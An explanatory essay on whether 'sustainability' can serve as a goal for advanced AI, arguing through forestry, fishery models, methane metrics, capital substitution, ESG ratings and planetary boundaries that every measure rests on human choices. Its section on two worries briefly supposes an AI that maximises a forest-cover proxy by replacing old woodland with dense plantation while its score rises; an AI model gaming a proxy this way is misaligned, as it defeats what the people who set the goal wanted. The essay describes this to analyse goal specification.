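# Whose measure defines sustainability? Human-relative value terms in the goals given to AI

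## What is the objection to giving an AI the goal of sustainability?

Sustainability is the capacity of a practice or system to continue for a long time without using up what it depends on. Governments and companies have adopted it as a goal, and people often propose it as a goal for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), as if any sufficiently intelligent system would recognise what the word means. The objection is that sustainability is a human measure, because people chose what should last, for whom and for how long.

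Telling an AI to manage a forest sustainably doesn't specify what it should sustain. Suppose a company owns 8,000 hectares of woodland, cuts 100 hectares a year as the trees reach 80 years, and replants them at once. After 80 years, the forest has 100 hectares of every age up to 80, and it yields roughly the same volume of timber each year for as long as the soil holds up. But no tree gets past 80, so the forest has hardly any large hollow trunks or heavy dead wood, and the owls, beetles and fungi that need them disappear. The forest is sustainable for a sawmill that relies on its timber but not for the species of old woodland, and data on tree growth can't determine which of the two the AI should work towards.

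Real forests are more complicated, but the American case comes fairly close. After the Second World War, the United States government managed its forests on the principle of sustained yield, meaning a steady supply of timber. Cecilia Danks, writing about rural livelihoods in Trinity County, California, reports that heavy harvesting in the Pacific Northwest, especially in the late 1980s, altered the forests and put a number of animal and plant species at risk. She also blames logging roads, fire suppression and the conversion of forest to other uses along with clear-cutting, so the case is not a clean test. Still, sustained yield by itself does not count the loss of a species.

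### From Saxon timber to human needs

The best-known origin of the idea of sustainability is a fuel shortage. Hans Carl von Carlowitz (1645–1714) managed mining for the Saxon court in Freiberg. Around 1700, according to the forestry website Forstwirtschaft in Deutschland, the mines still had ore, but mining and smelting had used up the old forests nearby. In *Sylvicultura Oeconomica* (1713), his treatise on growing trees, Carlowitz argued that people should cut only as much wood as planned replanting could restore. *Hans Carl von Carlowitz and "Sustainability"*, on the Environment & Society Portal, credits this rule with guiding modern forestry. He wanted a "nachhaltende" (continuing) use of wood, and the German word for sustainability, *Nachhaltigkeit*, comes from the same root.

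Carlowitz was not the first to think along these lines. *The Invention of Sustainability* (2011) traces the German term back to the 1650s, and Carlowitz pointed to French forest ordinances as a model. According to Grober (2013), these ordinances required owners to set aside a quarter of every coppice (woodland that people cut young and let regrow from the stumps) to grow into tall forest. Grober concludes from this that sustainability always involves building up reserves, which means people give up a use today in favour of later uses and later users. In Saxony the later users were people who would need wood.

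The modern definition widened the concern from wood to everything people need. It comes from *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the World Commission on Environment and Development, usually called the Brundtland Report. The report defines sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The definition includes the idea of needs, above all the essential needs of the world's poor, to which the report gives overriding priority. It also includes the idea that technology and social organisation limit the environment's ability to meet needs now and later.

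So the definition treats the environment as a source of what people need. The World Commission on Environment and Development titled its chapter on other species "Species and Ecosystems: Resources for Development". A chapter title is weak evidence of what the commissioners valued, but the definition supports the same reading. If a species could go extinct without leaving any human need unmet, now or in any later generation, its loss would not make development less sustainable in the Brundtland sense.

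Some scholars of sustainability say bluntly that it depends on people. A chapter in Colfer and Byron's collection *People Managing Forests* (2001), in all likelihood Tainter's *Sustainable Rural Communities* (2001), describes sustainability as "a human dilemma, because ecosystems cannot care" whether they leak nutrients or lose species. The passage adds that many people do care, but the laws and management they set up to protect nature can become so costly that the protection may not last.

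The remark is right about ecosystems, at least on any ordinary view of what can care about anything, but it supports less than it seems to. An owl that starves when the old trees are gone is badly off from its own point of view, whatever anyone thinks about the forest. As far as anybody knows, only humans argue about what ought to last and write rules for it. Humans therefore define the measure, but that doesn't settle whether it should protect only them.

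### The argument step by step

An AI system's *objective* is what its developers build or train it to bring about, whether they wrote the objective down or the system learned it. A *measure of sustainability* is a rule for deciding which states or policies count as sustainable, and to what degree.

1. An AI can have sustainability as its objective only if it has some measure of sustainability.
2. Every measure of sustainability includes an answer to the questions of what is to last, for whom and for how long.
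3. Facts about forests, climates and economies do not answer those questions. People answer them, by drawing on what they care about.
4. So every measure of sustainability is human-relative: it depends on humans. (From 2 and 3.)
5. Intelligence alone does not lead a system to adopt a human-relative measure.
6. Therefore an advanced AI will not pursue what people mean by sustainability unless people choose a measure and succeed in giving it to the system. (From 1, 4 and 5.)

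The forest example makes premises 1 and 2 hard to deny. Competing measures of sustainability also support them, since some allow a factory to make up for a lost forest and others do not. Tainter leaves open whether even the social indicators of sustainability can be universal, or whether industrialised countries need their own.

An ecologist might dispute premise 3, because whether a population of owls will survive another century at a given rate of felling is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A defender of the objection can grant this, but somebody still had to choose owls rather than timber, and a century rather than a decade, before there was a fact to look up. They may still disagree about whether anything in nature favours one choice over another, and whether a choice must be arbitrary because people make it.

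Premise 5 concerns what an AI aims at, so it is compatible with an AI that fully understands what people mean by sustainability, much as a historian can understand a code of honour without living by it. Someone who rejects the premise has to hold both that there are truths about what is worth preserving and that any sufficiently intelligent system that grasped them would act on them. Some philosophers accept both claims.

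The objection shows only that the word "sustainability" is not enough to specify the goal. Sustainability may still be a good goal, and developers may still be able to give it to a machine.

### Three ways of depending on humans

The argument's weak point is the ambiguous term "human-relative" in step 4. Calling a value term human-relative can mean that humans made the term, that it serves human interests, or that human values determine where it applies. These are different properties, and the forest example includes a case of each without the others.

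Suppose humans write a rule that counts the forest as sustained in any year when the number of wood-boring beetle species does not fall. If the rule serves anyone, it serves the beetles. Applying it takes traps and a reference collection, and an AI with no idea what people want could get the same count as a human entomologist. The rule may have come from its writer's values, but nobody has to consult those values to apply it.

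A term can be useful to humans without depending on them in any other way. Suppose a monitoring system receives only data on rainfall and soil movement, and forms its own category for ground that tree roots hold in place. No human made the category, no language needs to have a word for it, and soil mechanics determines its boundary. It is still very useful to the people in the valley, who can use it to avoid felling trees where that would bring the hillside down on them.

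*Sustainability*, an essay in the Unitarian Universalist magazine *UU World*, pictures a wilderness that people decide never to enter, even for pleasure, because they value it for itself. For the remaining case, suppose an AI learns from thousands of people's verdicts on particular woods and forms an unnamed category that matches the places they would leave alone in this way. Human values determine the category's boundary, which could not be found from the age of the trees or a list of species alone. But humans did not make the category, and respecting it means giving up timber, access and enjoyment. One could reply that people have an interest in getting whatever they value, so the wilderness does serve them, but this makes "interest" too broad to distinguish a person who gives up the wood from one who takes it, since both would be serving themselves.

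Carlowitz's rule of 1713 is human-relative in two of the three ways. People made it and it serves people, but how fast trees grow determines how much wood they may cut. The Brundtland definition is human-relative in all three ways, since nobody can say where "essential needs" end without some judgement about what a human life requires.

The kinds of dependence differ in how much trouble they make for an AI. A term's human origin is no obstacle. Humans made the term "electron", and nobody expects an intelligent machine to have difficulty with electrons. A machine can also apply a term that serves human interests. For example, which mushrooms are safe for people to eat depends on chemistry and human physiology, which an investigator of any species could study. This kind of dependence does bear on premise 5, because a system with no concern for people has no reason of its own to care which mushrooms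 are safe. The hardest kind of term for a machine to apply is a value-laden category, whose boundary is set by human values. Nobody can find that boundary reliably without knowing what people care about, so an AI would have to learn it from people or get it wrong.

### For whom the forest should last

The disagreement over the forest is partly about what has *intrinsic value*, or value for its own sake, as opposed to *instrumental value*, or value as a means to something else. On a human-centred (or anthropocentric) view, only humans have intrinsic value, and the forest matters for its timber, its clean water and the pleasure of walking in it. A sentientist view gives intrinsic value to every being that can feel, which includes the owl and possibly the beetle, but not the fungus. An ecocentric view gives it to ecosystems, species or the biosphere as wholes, so the loss of the old woodland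 is bad in itself even if no creature suffers.

An essay in UU World argues against treating sustainability as a purely human-centred aim by drawing a comparison with slavery. A slave-owner who works people at a pace they can bear for a lifetime does better than one who works them to death, but "sustainable slavery" is still a horror, because a human being is not a stock that others maintain for their use. The essay then raises the possibility that the same is true of the earth. The example clearly shows that a practice can last and still be wrong. But it applies to forests only if the earth, like the slave, has value of its own, which a human-centred thinker denies.

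Andrea Owe and Seth Baum have criticised most work on AI and sustainability for being human-centred. A developer could instead write a sentientist or ecocentric objective, and the resulting measure would no longer serve humans alone. But humans would still have made the measure, and they would still have to decide how to weigh, for example, a number of owls against a species of beetle.

### Two opposite worries

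People who raise the objection may be afraid of either of two things, and it helps to keep them apart.

One worry is that an AI will fail to share the human measure. Developers can't specify "a good forest" directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Foresters use proxies too. A chapter in the collection by Colfer and Byron assesses sustainability in West Kalimantan, Indonesia, using change in forest cover, observed by remote sensing. That is a sensible shortcut for researchers who know what they are looking for. But an AI with forest cover as its whole objective could replace a slow-growing, patchy old wood with a dense plantation, and its score would rise over the years while most of what people wanted from the forest was lost. An AI could do this without being hostile or stupid, simply because it is good at raising its score.

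The opposite worry is that an AI will share the human measure so closely that it also adopts human partiality and error. This is a risk of *value learning*, in which an AI infers what people want from their choices, judgements or texts instead of from a fixed formula. If such a system had perfectly learned the measure used by the mine administrators of Carlowitz's Saxony, it would have concluded that a forest is a store of fuel.

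Foresters have since changed their minds. *Three hundred years of applied sustainability in forestry* (Schmithüsen, 2013) describes the move from sustainable wood production to management for many functions at once. Danks reports a similar turn in the US Forest Service, from timber production to "ecosystem management", under pressure from environmental damage and public concern. People were able to make those corrections because forests managed by the old measure could still be managed in other ways. A machine that had copied the measure of 1713 or 1950 and applied it very efficiently might have left them far fewer alternatives. Such a system would also copy some people's judgements more than others', because their views reach the training data far more often. People not yet born contribute nothing to that data, although the Brundtland definition is meant to protect their needs.

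Both worries can apply to the same system, which might pick up its teachers' indifference to beetles and also misread their concern for owls. But the remedies conflict. Training an AI on more human judgement, and fitting that judgement more exactly, makes it less likely to mistake a plantation for a forest but more likely to ignore whatever its teachers currently overlook.

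## What must be chosen before sustainability can be measured?

Deciding what should last, for whom and for how long is not yet enough to compare two policies. Anyone who wants to measure sustainability also has to say how little is too little, what may stand in for what, and how much else they would give up for it. That makes six choices:

1. What should last? It could be a stock of fish, a yearly catch, a species, a climate or human well-being.
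2. For whom should it last? The answer might be people alive today, later generations, or other living things as well.
3. Over what time? A twenty-year plan and a hundred-year plan can rank the same policies in opposite orders.
4. At what threshold does a loss count as failure? Some rules forbid any decline, and others allow a dip if a recovery follows.
5. What may replace what? A new plantation may or may not make up for an old wood, and a factory may or may not make up for either.
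6. How much weight does sustainability get against other goals, such as relieving poverty now?

In *Sustainability: An Interdisciplinary Guide* (1992), the economist John Pezzey defines sustainability as "non-declining utility of a representative member of society for millennia into the future". "Utility" is the economists' word for well-being, so the definition is about sustaining human well-being, and an owl counts only to the extent that it affects people. Anything may replace anything else if people end up no worse off. Pezzey chose "millennia" because a few thousand years is far longer than any political timescale but too short for much natural genetic change in humans. He treats sustainability as a highly desirable goal, but no longer insists that it override every other goal.

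Other people could reasonably choose differently at almost every point. Suppose well-being rises from 10 to 14 for half the population and falls from 10 to 7 for the other half. The average rises from 10 to 10.5, so the representative member is better off, although half of the real members are worse off. Under the Brundtland definition, which gives priority to the poor, the verdict would be different if the losers were poor. Pezzey's threshold is strict, since one bad decade in three thousand years would violate it. The economist David Pearce allowed temporary falls in welfare.

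### Three fisheries that can all last

A fishery might look like a case where biology settles the matter, because fish either replace themselves or they don't. Fisheries economists often start from a simple model of the 1950s, whose workings QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online lecture, derives step by step. A stock of *x* tonnes grows each year by

G(x) = r × x × (1 − x/K)

where *r* is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded stock and *K* is the largest stock that the water can support. Growth is low when there are few fish to spawn and low again when the fish crowd each other, and it peaks in between.

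With a maximum growth rate *r* of 0.4 a year and a carrying capacity *K* of 1,000 tonnes, a stock of 100 tonnes grows by 36 tonnes a year (0.4 × 100 × 0.9), and so does a stock of 900 tonnes (0.4 × 900 × 0.1). A fleet that puts in the same effort every year catches a constant share *F* of the stock. For each *F* below *r*, the stock settles at a single level, *K* × (1 − *F*/*r*), where growth replaces the catch. The largest catch that can be sustained is *rK*/4, or 100 tonnes a year, from a stock of half the carrying capacity.

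| Lasting stock (tonnes) | Share caught each year | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Years to make up half of a small loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 36 | about 17 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | about 3 |
| 900 | 4% | 36 | under 2 |

In the model, all three fisheries go on for ever, so all three are sustainable if "sustainable" means only that the catch can continue. If it means getting the most food year after year, the choice is 500. Fisheries managers around the world adopted this target, called maximum sustainable yield, after the Second World War. Someone who wants plenty of fish left for seals and seabirds would choose 900.

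Hardly anyone who could choose freely would pick a stock of 100 over 900, since at 100 the fleet works nine times as hard for the same catch. But managers rarely can choose freely. Suppose they inherit the stock of 100. To reach 900, they would have to stop all fishing for about eleven years and forgo nearly 400 tonnes of fish, after which the fleet would land the same 36 tonnes a year as before. If only the catch counts, that is a pure loss. Stopping for six years to reach 500 means forgoing 216 tonnes, but the larger catches make up for this within four years of reopening. The crews would still need something to live on for those six years, and the people who give up their income may not be the ones who later get the fish.

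Facts can narrow the choice, and here they narrow it a good deal. Suppose the managers set a fixed quota of 36 tonnes instead of a fixed effort. According to teaching notes from the University of Leicester, the higher of the two stock levels is stable under a fixed catch and the lower one is not. If a cold spring cuts the stock from 100 to 90 tonnes, it grows by only about 33 tonnes that year, but the fleet still takes 36. The shortfall widens every year, and after eight years almost nothing is left. A fixed quota of 100 tonnes at the supposedly ideal stock of 500 is risky too. When QuantEcon added random good and bad years to the model, several simulated stocks fell to zero under the fixed quota, while those under constant effort kept recovering.

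QuantEcon lists the Peruvian anchovy in the 1970s and the Newfoundland cod in 1992 among the fisheries that collapsed under management by maximum sustainable yield. The same approach has worked elsewhere. Lingcod off the US Pacific coast fell in 1993 to about 27% of the stock that gives the largest lasting catch. Managers then cut fishing sharply and declared the stock rebuilt in 2005, though an unusually large number of young fish in 1999 also helped it recover. So biologists can tell managers that some policies are much riskier than others, but not how large a chance of collapse is acceptable for an extra 64 tonnes a year.

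Combining many fisheries into one figure also requires deciding how much each stock counts. The fisheries certifier MSC (2026) reports that the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency for food and farming, classed 62.4% of the world's fish stocks as biologically sustainable in its 2026 report, down from 64.5% in its previous one. MSC adds that the FAO had changed its method and analysed more stocks, so part of the fall may not be real. A share of stocks counts a small stock as much as a huge one, which suits someone worried about losing distinct populations of fish. Someone worried about the food supply would rather weight each stock by the tonnes landed from it, which would give a higher figure if the big stocks are in better shape than the small ones and a lower one if they are in worse shape.

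### One tonne of methane or fifty of carbon dioxide

The choice of time period alone can reverse a decision about greenhouse gases. Suppose an agency can afford to prevent either a 1-tonne methane leak from a pipeline or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, but not both. To compare them, it needs to know how many tonnes of CO2 do as much harm as a tonne of methane. The usual answer is methane's *global warming potential*, the extra energy that a tonne of methane traps over a chosen number of years divided by the extra energy that a tonne of CO2 traps over the same years.

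Methane is a much stronger greenhouse gas than CO2, but it lasts only about 12 years in the air on average, while much of any CO2 emission stays for centuries. Methane's warming effect relative to CO2 therefore shrinks as the calculation covers more years. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, puts the warming potential of methane from fossil sources at 82.5 times that of CO2 over 20 years and 29.8 times over 100 years. If the agency counts warming over 20 years, the pipeline repair is worth 82.5 tonnes of CO2 and the agency should choose it, but over 100 years the repair is worth less than 30 tonnes and the agency should cut the CO2 instead.

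Scientific uncertainty does not explain the reversal. The IPCC gives a margin of ±25.8 for the 20-year figure and ±11 for the 100-year figure. Within those margins, the 20-year value is at least 56.7 and the 100-year value is at most 40.8, so 50 tonnes always falls between them.

Most climate policy uses 100 years. Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha (2023) recall in *Overview*, a set of slides for an IPCC workshop, that the panel's 1990 report gave values for 20, 100 and 500 years only as "candidates for discussion". The governments that negotiated the Kyoto Protocol then chose 100. The IPCC's second assessment gave methane a value of 56 over 20 years and 21 over 100. Scientists have since raised both figures by more than 40%, but the agency would have faced the same dilemma with the old figures, because better physics has not shown which of the two to use.

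The purpose of a comparison can justify the choice of a period. An agency that wants to keep warming below a set limit, and expects temperatures to peak in forty years, has a good reason to look about forty years ahead. The IPCC declines to recommend any one metric because the right one depends on what the user is comparing gases for. But someone must still choose the limit and the reason for having it. Looking 20 years ahead suits people who fear damage soon, for instance to coral reefs that are already close to dying, while looking a century ahead gives more weight to people born later.

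The agency also has to decide what to measure. Global warming potential adds up the energy trapped over the whole period. Another IPCC measure, the *global temperature-change potential*, compares how much warmer the gases leave the world at the end of it. After 100 years most of the methane has gone, and a tonne of fossil methane equals only 7.5 tonnes of CO2 on this measure. An AI told to cut emissions "in the most sustainable way" would therefore repair the pipeline or leave it leaking depending on which column of an IPCC table its developers had used, and they might never have thought of that choice as a decision about whom to protect.

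### A forest for a factory

Suppose a country clears a forest worth 50 million dollars and builds a factory worth 60 million in its place. Economists call the forest natural capital and the factory made capital, where *capital* means a stock that yields something useful over time. *Weak sustainability* is the view that made capital can replace natural capital, so a country need only keep the total from falling. Here the total rises by 10 million, so the swap counts as sustainable. *Strong sustainability* is the view that some natural capital cannot be replaced, so a country must maintain it separately. If the forest is irreplaceable in this sense, the country has lost 50 million dollars of natural capital that the factory cannot make up for.

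The case for the weak view comes mainly from two economists, Robert Solow and John Hartwick. Solow argued that we owe future people the capacity to live as well as we do, but not any particular forest or seam of coal, since we don't know what they will want or be able to make. In 1974 he showed that an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource can keep consumption constant forever if it builds up made capital fast enough while using less and less of the resource. In the standard version of his model, this works with a steady population and no technical progress, provided that capital contributes a larger share of output than the resource does. In 1977 Hartwick supplied the matching policy rule, which is to invest everything the resource earns beyond the cost of extracting it. Norway comes close to doing this with its oil, and its state fund has grown to more than a trillion dollars.

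Herman Daly, the best-known economist on the strong side, thought instead that natural and made capital are mostly complements. People need them together, so whichever is scarcer limits what they can produce. A second sawmill adds nothing when there are no trees left to saw. He also argued against treating the two as near-perfect substitutes. If a factory could do everything a forest does, the reverse would also be true, and people who already had forests would have had no reason to build factories.

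Nauru is the favorite example of critics of weak sustainability. Phosphate mining made about 80% of this small Pacific island uninhabitable. The islanders put part of the proceeds into a trust fund, worth perhaps a billion dollars at its height, and then lost nearly all of it, largely in the Asian financial crisis. Their loss shows a risk that the weak test does not measure while the fund holds its value, which is that the fund can disappear in a few years and nobody can restore the island. The example does not refute the weak view, however, because a country that loses its fund has let its total capital fall and so fails the weak test as well.

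Part of this dispute is about facts. Whether factories can take over what forests do depends on soils, water and technology, and the answer differs from one natural service to another. People replaced firewood long ago, but nobody knows how to build a substitute for the ozone layer. Pezzey reads the rule that natural capital must not decline as a condition for sustaining human well-being, which holds if there are limits to what made capital can replace. On that reading, Solow and Daly both want to sustain human well-being and disagree about how far made capital can replace natural capital, so evidence could bring them closer together.

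Evidence would not persuade someone who thinks the old wood has intrinsic value. The figure of 50 million also depends on unstated choices about what to count. If the valuers counted only timber, and the forest also prevents 15 million dollars' worth of flooding, the forest is worth 65 million and the swap fails even the weak test. To include the beetles, the valuers would have to put a price on them.

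Wilfred Beckerman, another economist, attacked both views. He thought weak sustainability was redundant because economists already called keeping people well off "welfare". He found strong sustainability morally repugnant because a country that must save every species at any cost will spend money on obscure beetles while some of its people have no clean water. This objection works against an absolute version of strong sustainability, which few people have to defend. A country can protect the natural capital it can't do without, as those who draw up planetary limits try to do, and let the rest compete with clean water for funds. It then has to decide which natural capital that is, which again depends on whose needs it counts.

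### What happens when professionals measure it

Even people who measure sustainability for a living disagree about it. Investors buy *ESG ratings*, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six leading agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99. For environmental performance alone, the ESG agencies' average correlation was 0.53.

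The researchers then traced the disagreement to three sources. To do this, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and estimated how each agency combined its category scores into an overall rating. Differences in *scope*, such as one agency counting lobbying and another leaving it out, accounted for 38% of the disagreement. Differences in *measurement*, where agencies use different indicators for the same category, accounted for 56%. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Differences in *weight*, meaning how much each category counts towards the total, accounted for only 6%.

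These figures suggest that disputes about sustainability are only partly about values. Differences in scope and weight look like differences about what matters, and they make up less than half of the total. Some of the remaining 56% is plain bias. Berg and colleagues found that an agency with a good opinion of a company tends to mark it up in every category, and that this explains 15% of the variation in category scores. But an agency that judges employers by court cases instead of staff turnover has also taken a view, intentionally or not, of what it means to treat workers well. The 56% therefore includes both errors and judgements, in proportions that nobody has measured.

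The split also depends on how one groups the indicators. If the researchers had grouped only identical indicators, they would have had to attribute all of the disagreement to scope, as if the agencies had nothing in common, so they reasonably rejected that approach. They got consistent results when they grouped the indicators by an independent set of categories, and when they repeated the analysis on 2017 data without one of the agencies.

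In a later piece with the same title, Berg (2025) argues that the agencies will go on disagreeing because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to predict. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower has defaulted, but no comparable event settles whether a company is sustainable. He wants all companies to report the same facts about themselves, but warns that regulating how agencies interpret those facts could hold back innovation. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also oppose a standard rating, because it would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies would learn to manipulate it.

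### Can a definition end the dispute?

Steve Connelly, who studies town planning, follows Michael Jacobs in calling sustainable development an *essentially contested concept*, a term from the philosopher W. B. Gallie (*Mapping Sustainable Development as a Contested Concept*, Connelly 2007). Such a concept has a vague core that nearly everyone accepts and several incompatible ways of putting it into practice, each with a legitimate claim to the name. Democracy is the usual example. People who argue about whether a country without proportional representation is really democratic already understand the word, so a better definition wouldn't settle the argument. Connelly therefore thinks that holding everyone to one definition of sustainable development misunderstands what kind of concept it is.

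Connelly's evidence includes interviews with officials at a council in northern England that ran a well-regarded sustainability programme. Its published aims balanced the economy, the environment and local communities. One officer insisted that the programme was a response to the global environmental crisis and must not expand into social and economic issues. Another thought that building up communities mattered more than the environmental results. A third recalled the struggle to include disabled access and unemployment in the indicators, against colleagues who said this wasn't sustainable development. Connelly reports that all of them believed passionately in sustainable development. These are only a few officials from one council, but similar disagreements are common on committees with a broad, appealing aim.

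Connelly also objects to placing all the views on a line from weak to strong. Suppose two people both oppose the factory, one because she wants the forest left wild even if the villagers lose their grazing, the other because he wants the villagers to graze it. They would be close together on the line even though they want opposite things. Connelly would instead place views in a triangle with economic growth, environmental protection and social justice at its corners. Sustainable development is a region around the middle with no sharp edge. Some people openly place themselves outside it, such as free-market economists who think the concept gets in the way of growth and deep ecologists who think it concedes too much to people. The term therefore has limits, but Connelly, citing the planning scholars Susan Owens and Richard Cowell, notes that its general meaning leaves room for quite different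 visions of a sustainable society.

A definition can still make sustainability measurable. If a fisheries agency defines "sustainable" as a stock of at least 500 tonnes, anyone with a survey vessel can check whether a fishery complies. But people who wanted a minimum of 900 tonnes haven't misunderstood the word, and they will still disagree with the agency about the threshold.

Calling a concept essentially contested can excuse anything, and Connelly complains that companies use the label to cover harmful policies. But measures of a contested concept can still be shown to be wrong. A fixed quota that wipes out the fish fails by the standard of the people who set it, and a valuation that leaves out floods is wrong even for someone who cares only about money. Such criticism rules out many bad measures. The remaining measures are consistent and well informed but still conflict, so somebody has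 to choose among them.

Connelly admits that this puts practical people in the odd position of having to act as though their own conception were the ideal while knowing it is one of several. The council could leave its wording vague and let its officers work toward different goals. A developer who writes an objective for an AI has less room to be vague, because a system that must choose between the pipeline and the 50 tonnes of CO2 will act on some answer to each of the six questions, even if nobody gave it one on purpose.

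## Can sustainability be defined without human values, and is it arbitrary if not?

If facts alone could answer the six questions, developers could leave them to the AI. Two proposals come close to defining sustainability without human values. One defines it by how long something can last, and the other starts from the planet's physical limits.

### How long can this last?

In everyday use, a farm, a dictatorship or a musical note is sustainable if it can keep going. Colocousis, Rebellon and colleagues (2015), in *How long can we keep doing this?*, want scholars to return to that meaning. They would leave justice and the arts out of the definition unless evidence shows that a society can't last without them. They think equality might qualify, since researchers can measure it and too little of it might bring a society down. They think the case for justice is weaker, because people can sustain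 oppression for a very long time. Their motive is partly political. They suspect, but didn't test, that many conservatives reject environmental policy because activists have tied it to progressive causes.

On their definition, sustainability is a question of fact. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, is a famous attempt to answer it. As *Ecological limits* recounts, the researchers modelled the world up to 2100 and found that business as usual would end in collapse as non-renewable resources ran out. Sceptics replied that the world had more resources than the model assumed. The researchers then doubled the stock, and the model economy still collapsed, this time from pollution. The two sides could argue about quantities without having to agree on what a good society is.

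Somebody has to specify what is being sustained before anyone can work out how long it will last. Take a wood of 1,000 oaks in which ten oaks die each year and beeches grow up in their place. As a wood, it can last indefinitely. As an oak wood, if that means at least half the trees are oaks, it lasts 50 years. As habitat for a rare moth that needs at least 100 oaks, it lasts 90 years. An ecologist can get all three answers from the same tree count, so the count doesn't determine which one to use.

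Hardly anyone would want an AI to protect whatever can last longest, although that rule would need no further human judgement. It would favour a planet like Mars over a forest, because Mars has been cold, dry and nearly unchanging for about three billion years, far longer than any forest has lasted.

Colocousis and colleagues accept that something can last without being worth keeping. They imagine a totalitarian state that manages its natural resources very well, partly because it enslaves minorities to build solar panels. By their definition this state is sustainable. They conclude that sustainability is not a virtue in its own right, and that people have to make the value judgements their definition leaves out by weighing sustainability against other values. That works for a government, which can ask scientists how long a policy could last and then decide whether it wants the policy. But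 an AI whose only goal was sustainability in this sense would have no reason to object to the slavery.

The definition's defenders do keep one value, avoiding ecological collapse, which they call largely uncontroversial. It probably is uncontroversial among people. But they need a normal state to compare an ecosystem with in order to say when it has collapsed. Their example is the Holocene, the geological epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, after the last ice age.

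### The planet's limits

The Holocene is also the baseline for *planetary boundaries*, the best-known attempt to derive limits for humanity from physical science. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009 in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity*. They picked nine processes that keep the planet in its present state, such as the climate, the ozone layer and the cycles of nitrogen and phosphorus. For seven of these, they set a limit on a measurable quantity, such as the concentration of CO2 in the air. They did not yet set limits for the other two, chemical pollution and airborne particles.

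Some of these processes have thresholds beyond which change sustains itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Past a certain point, which is determined by physics, the ice sheet would keep shrinking even if the climate stopped warming.

Scientists don't know exactly where the thresholds are, so they estimate a range and put the boundary at its cautious end. In 2009 the range for CO2 ran from 350 to 550 parts per million, and Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 350. CO2 passed that level in the late 1980s and is now above 420. If they had accepted more risk and chosen the middle of the range, 450, humanity would still be inside the limit. A revision in 2015 lowered the top of the range to 450, which makes 450 look like a reckless choice now, but evidence alone can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Rockström and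 colleagues acknowledge that choosing a safe distance from a threshold takes normative judgements. For processes without a known threshold, they set the boundary at a level they consider dangerous, which again depends on who is in danger.

The choice of baseline has a human reason too. According to *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, the Holocene is the only state of the planet that we know can support "the world as we know it". *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* calls it the reference point for the planet's "desired state". But the Earth has been in very different states. About 50 million years ago, it had no polar ice caps, and relatives of the alligator lived in the Arctic. The warming that led into the Holocene later made farming possible, but it was bad for mammoths because it destroyed most of the cold grassland where they fed. Human hunters probably helped to finish them off.

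Today's corals and owls also need a Holocene-like climate, so the baseline protects more than people, but the usual argument for it is about people. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* appeals to humanity's self-interest in avoiding tipping points, and it accepts a world warmer than the Holocene as the aim, in the hope that it will be safe for humanity. The Holocene therefore matters mainly as evidence of what people can live with.

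The latest assessment, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (September 2026), reports that humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026), four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate change, the loss of species and natural plant growth, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and pollution with synthetic chemicals and other human-made substances. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a zone of increasing risk, and all seven are getting worse. Ocean acidification was the most recent to cross its boundary, in 2025, according to Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Erde am Limit* (2026). Airborne particles and the ozone layer are still within their limits, though some regions, including South Asia, have too many particles in the air.

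These findings are alarming, and the value judgements behind the boundaries don't make them less so. Even someone who would welcome a hotter planet can't make the Greenland ice grow back. But the boundaries leave much undecided. The geographer Noel Castree points out that Rockström's call for a more equal world order does not follow from the research on boundaries. An AI whose only goal was to stay within all nine might ration fertiliser fairly, or it might let the poorest countries go without.

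### Does "sustainable" work like "cruel"?

Both proposals try to separate what "sustainable" describes from what it praises. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can do this for *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate. For example, calling an act cruel condemns it and also roughly describes it, whereas calling it bad gives almost no description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the name comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

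Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that, with some of these words, accepting a description is enough to commit people to an evaluation. If a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it is rude, and so bad in a way. Critics usually reply by applying the same reasoning to a word whose values many people reject, such as "lewd". If a dance is overtly sexual, it is lewd, and so bad in a way. But someone can agree that the dance is overtly sexual and see nothing wrong with it.

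The same test works on "sustainable". A labour camp that could run for a century is sustainable in the everyday sense, but few people would conclude that there is something good about it, and Colocousis and colleagues think that lasting makes a terrible thing worse. In that sense the word barely evaluates, but in a council's planning document "unsustainable" is plainly a criticism. People who use the word in these two ways can easily misunderstand each other.

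John McDowell argued in 1981 that with some thick concepts nobody can isolate the descriptive part. An outsider who didn't know why people condemn cruelty could memorise everything they had called cruel and still be unable to predict the next case. A beating, a joke and a deliberate silence can all be cruel, and they have little in common apart from what makes people condemn them. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in 2009 that philosophers can still separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of such concepts. In their analysis, the descriptive part may specify only a general type of feature, and the evaluation then determines which features of that type count. Calling a policy sustainable would then mean roughly that it keeps something going and that the thing is worth keeping.

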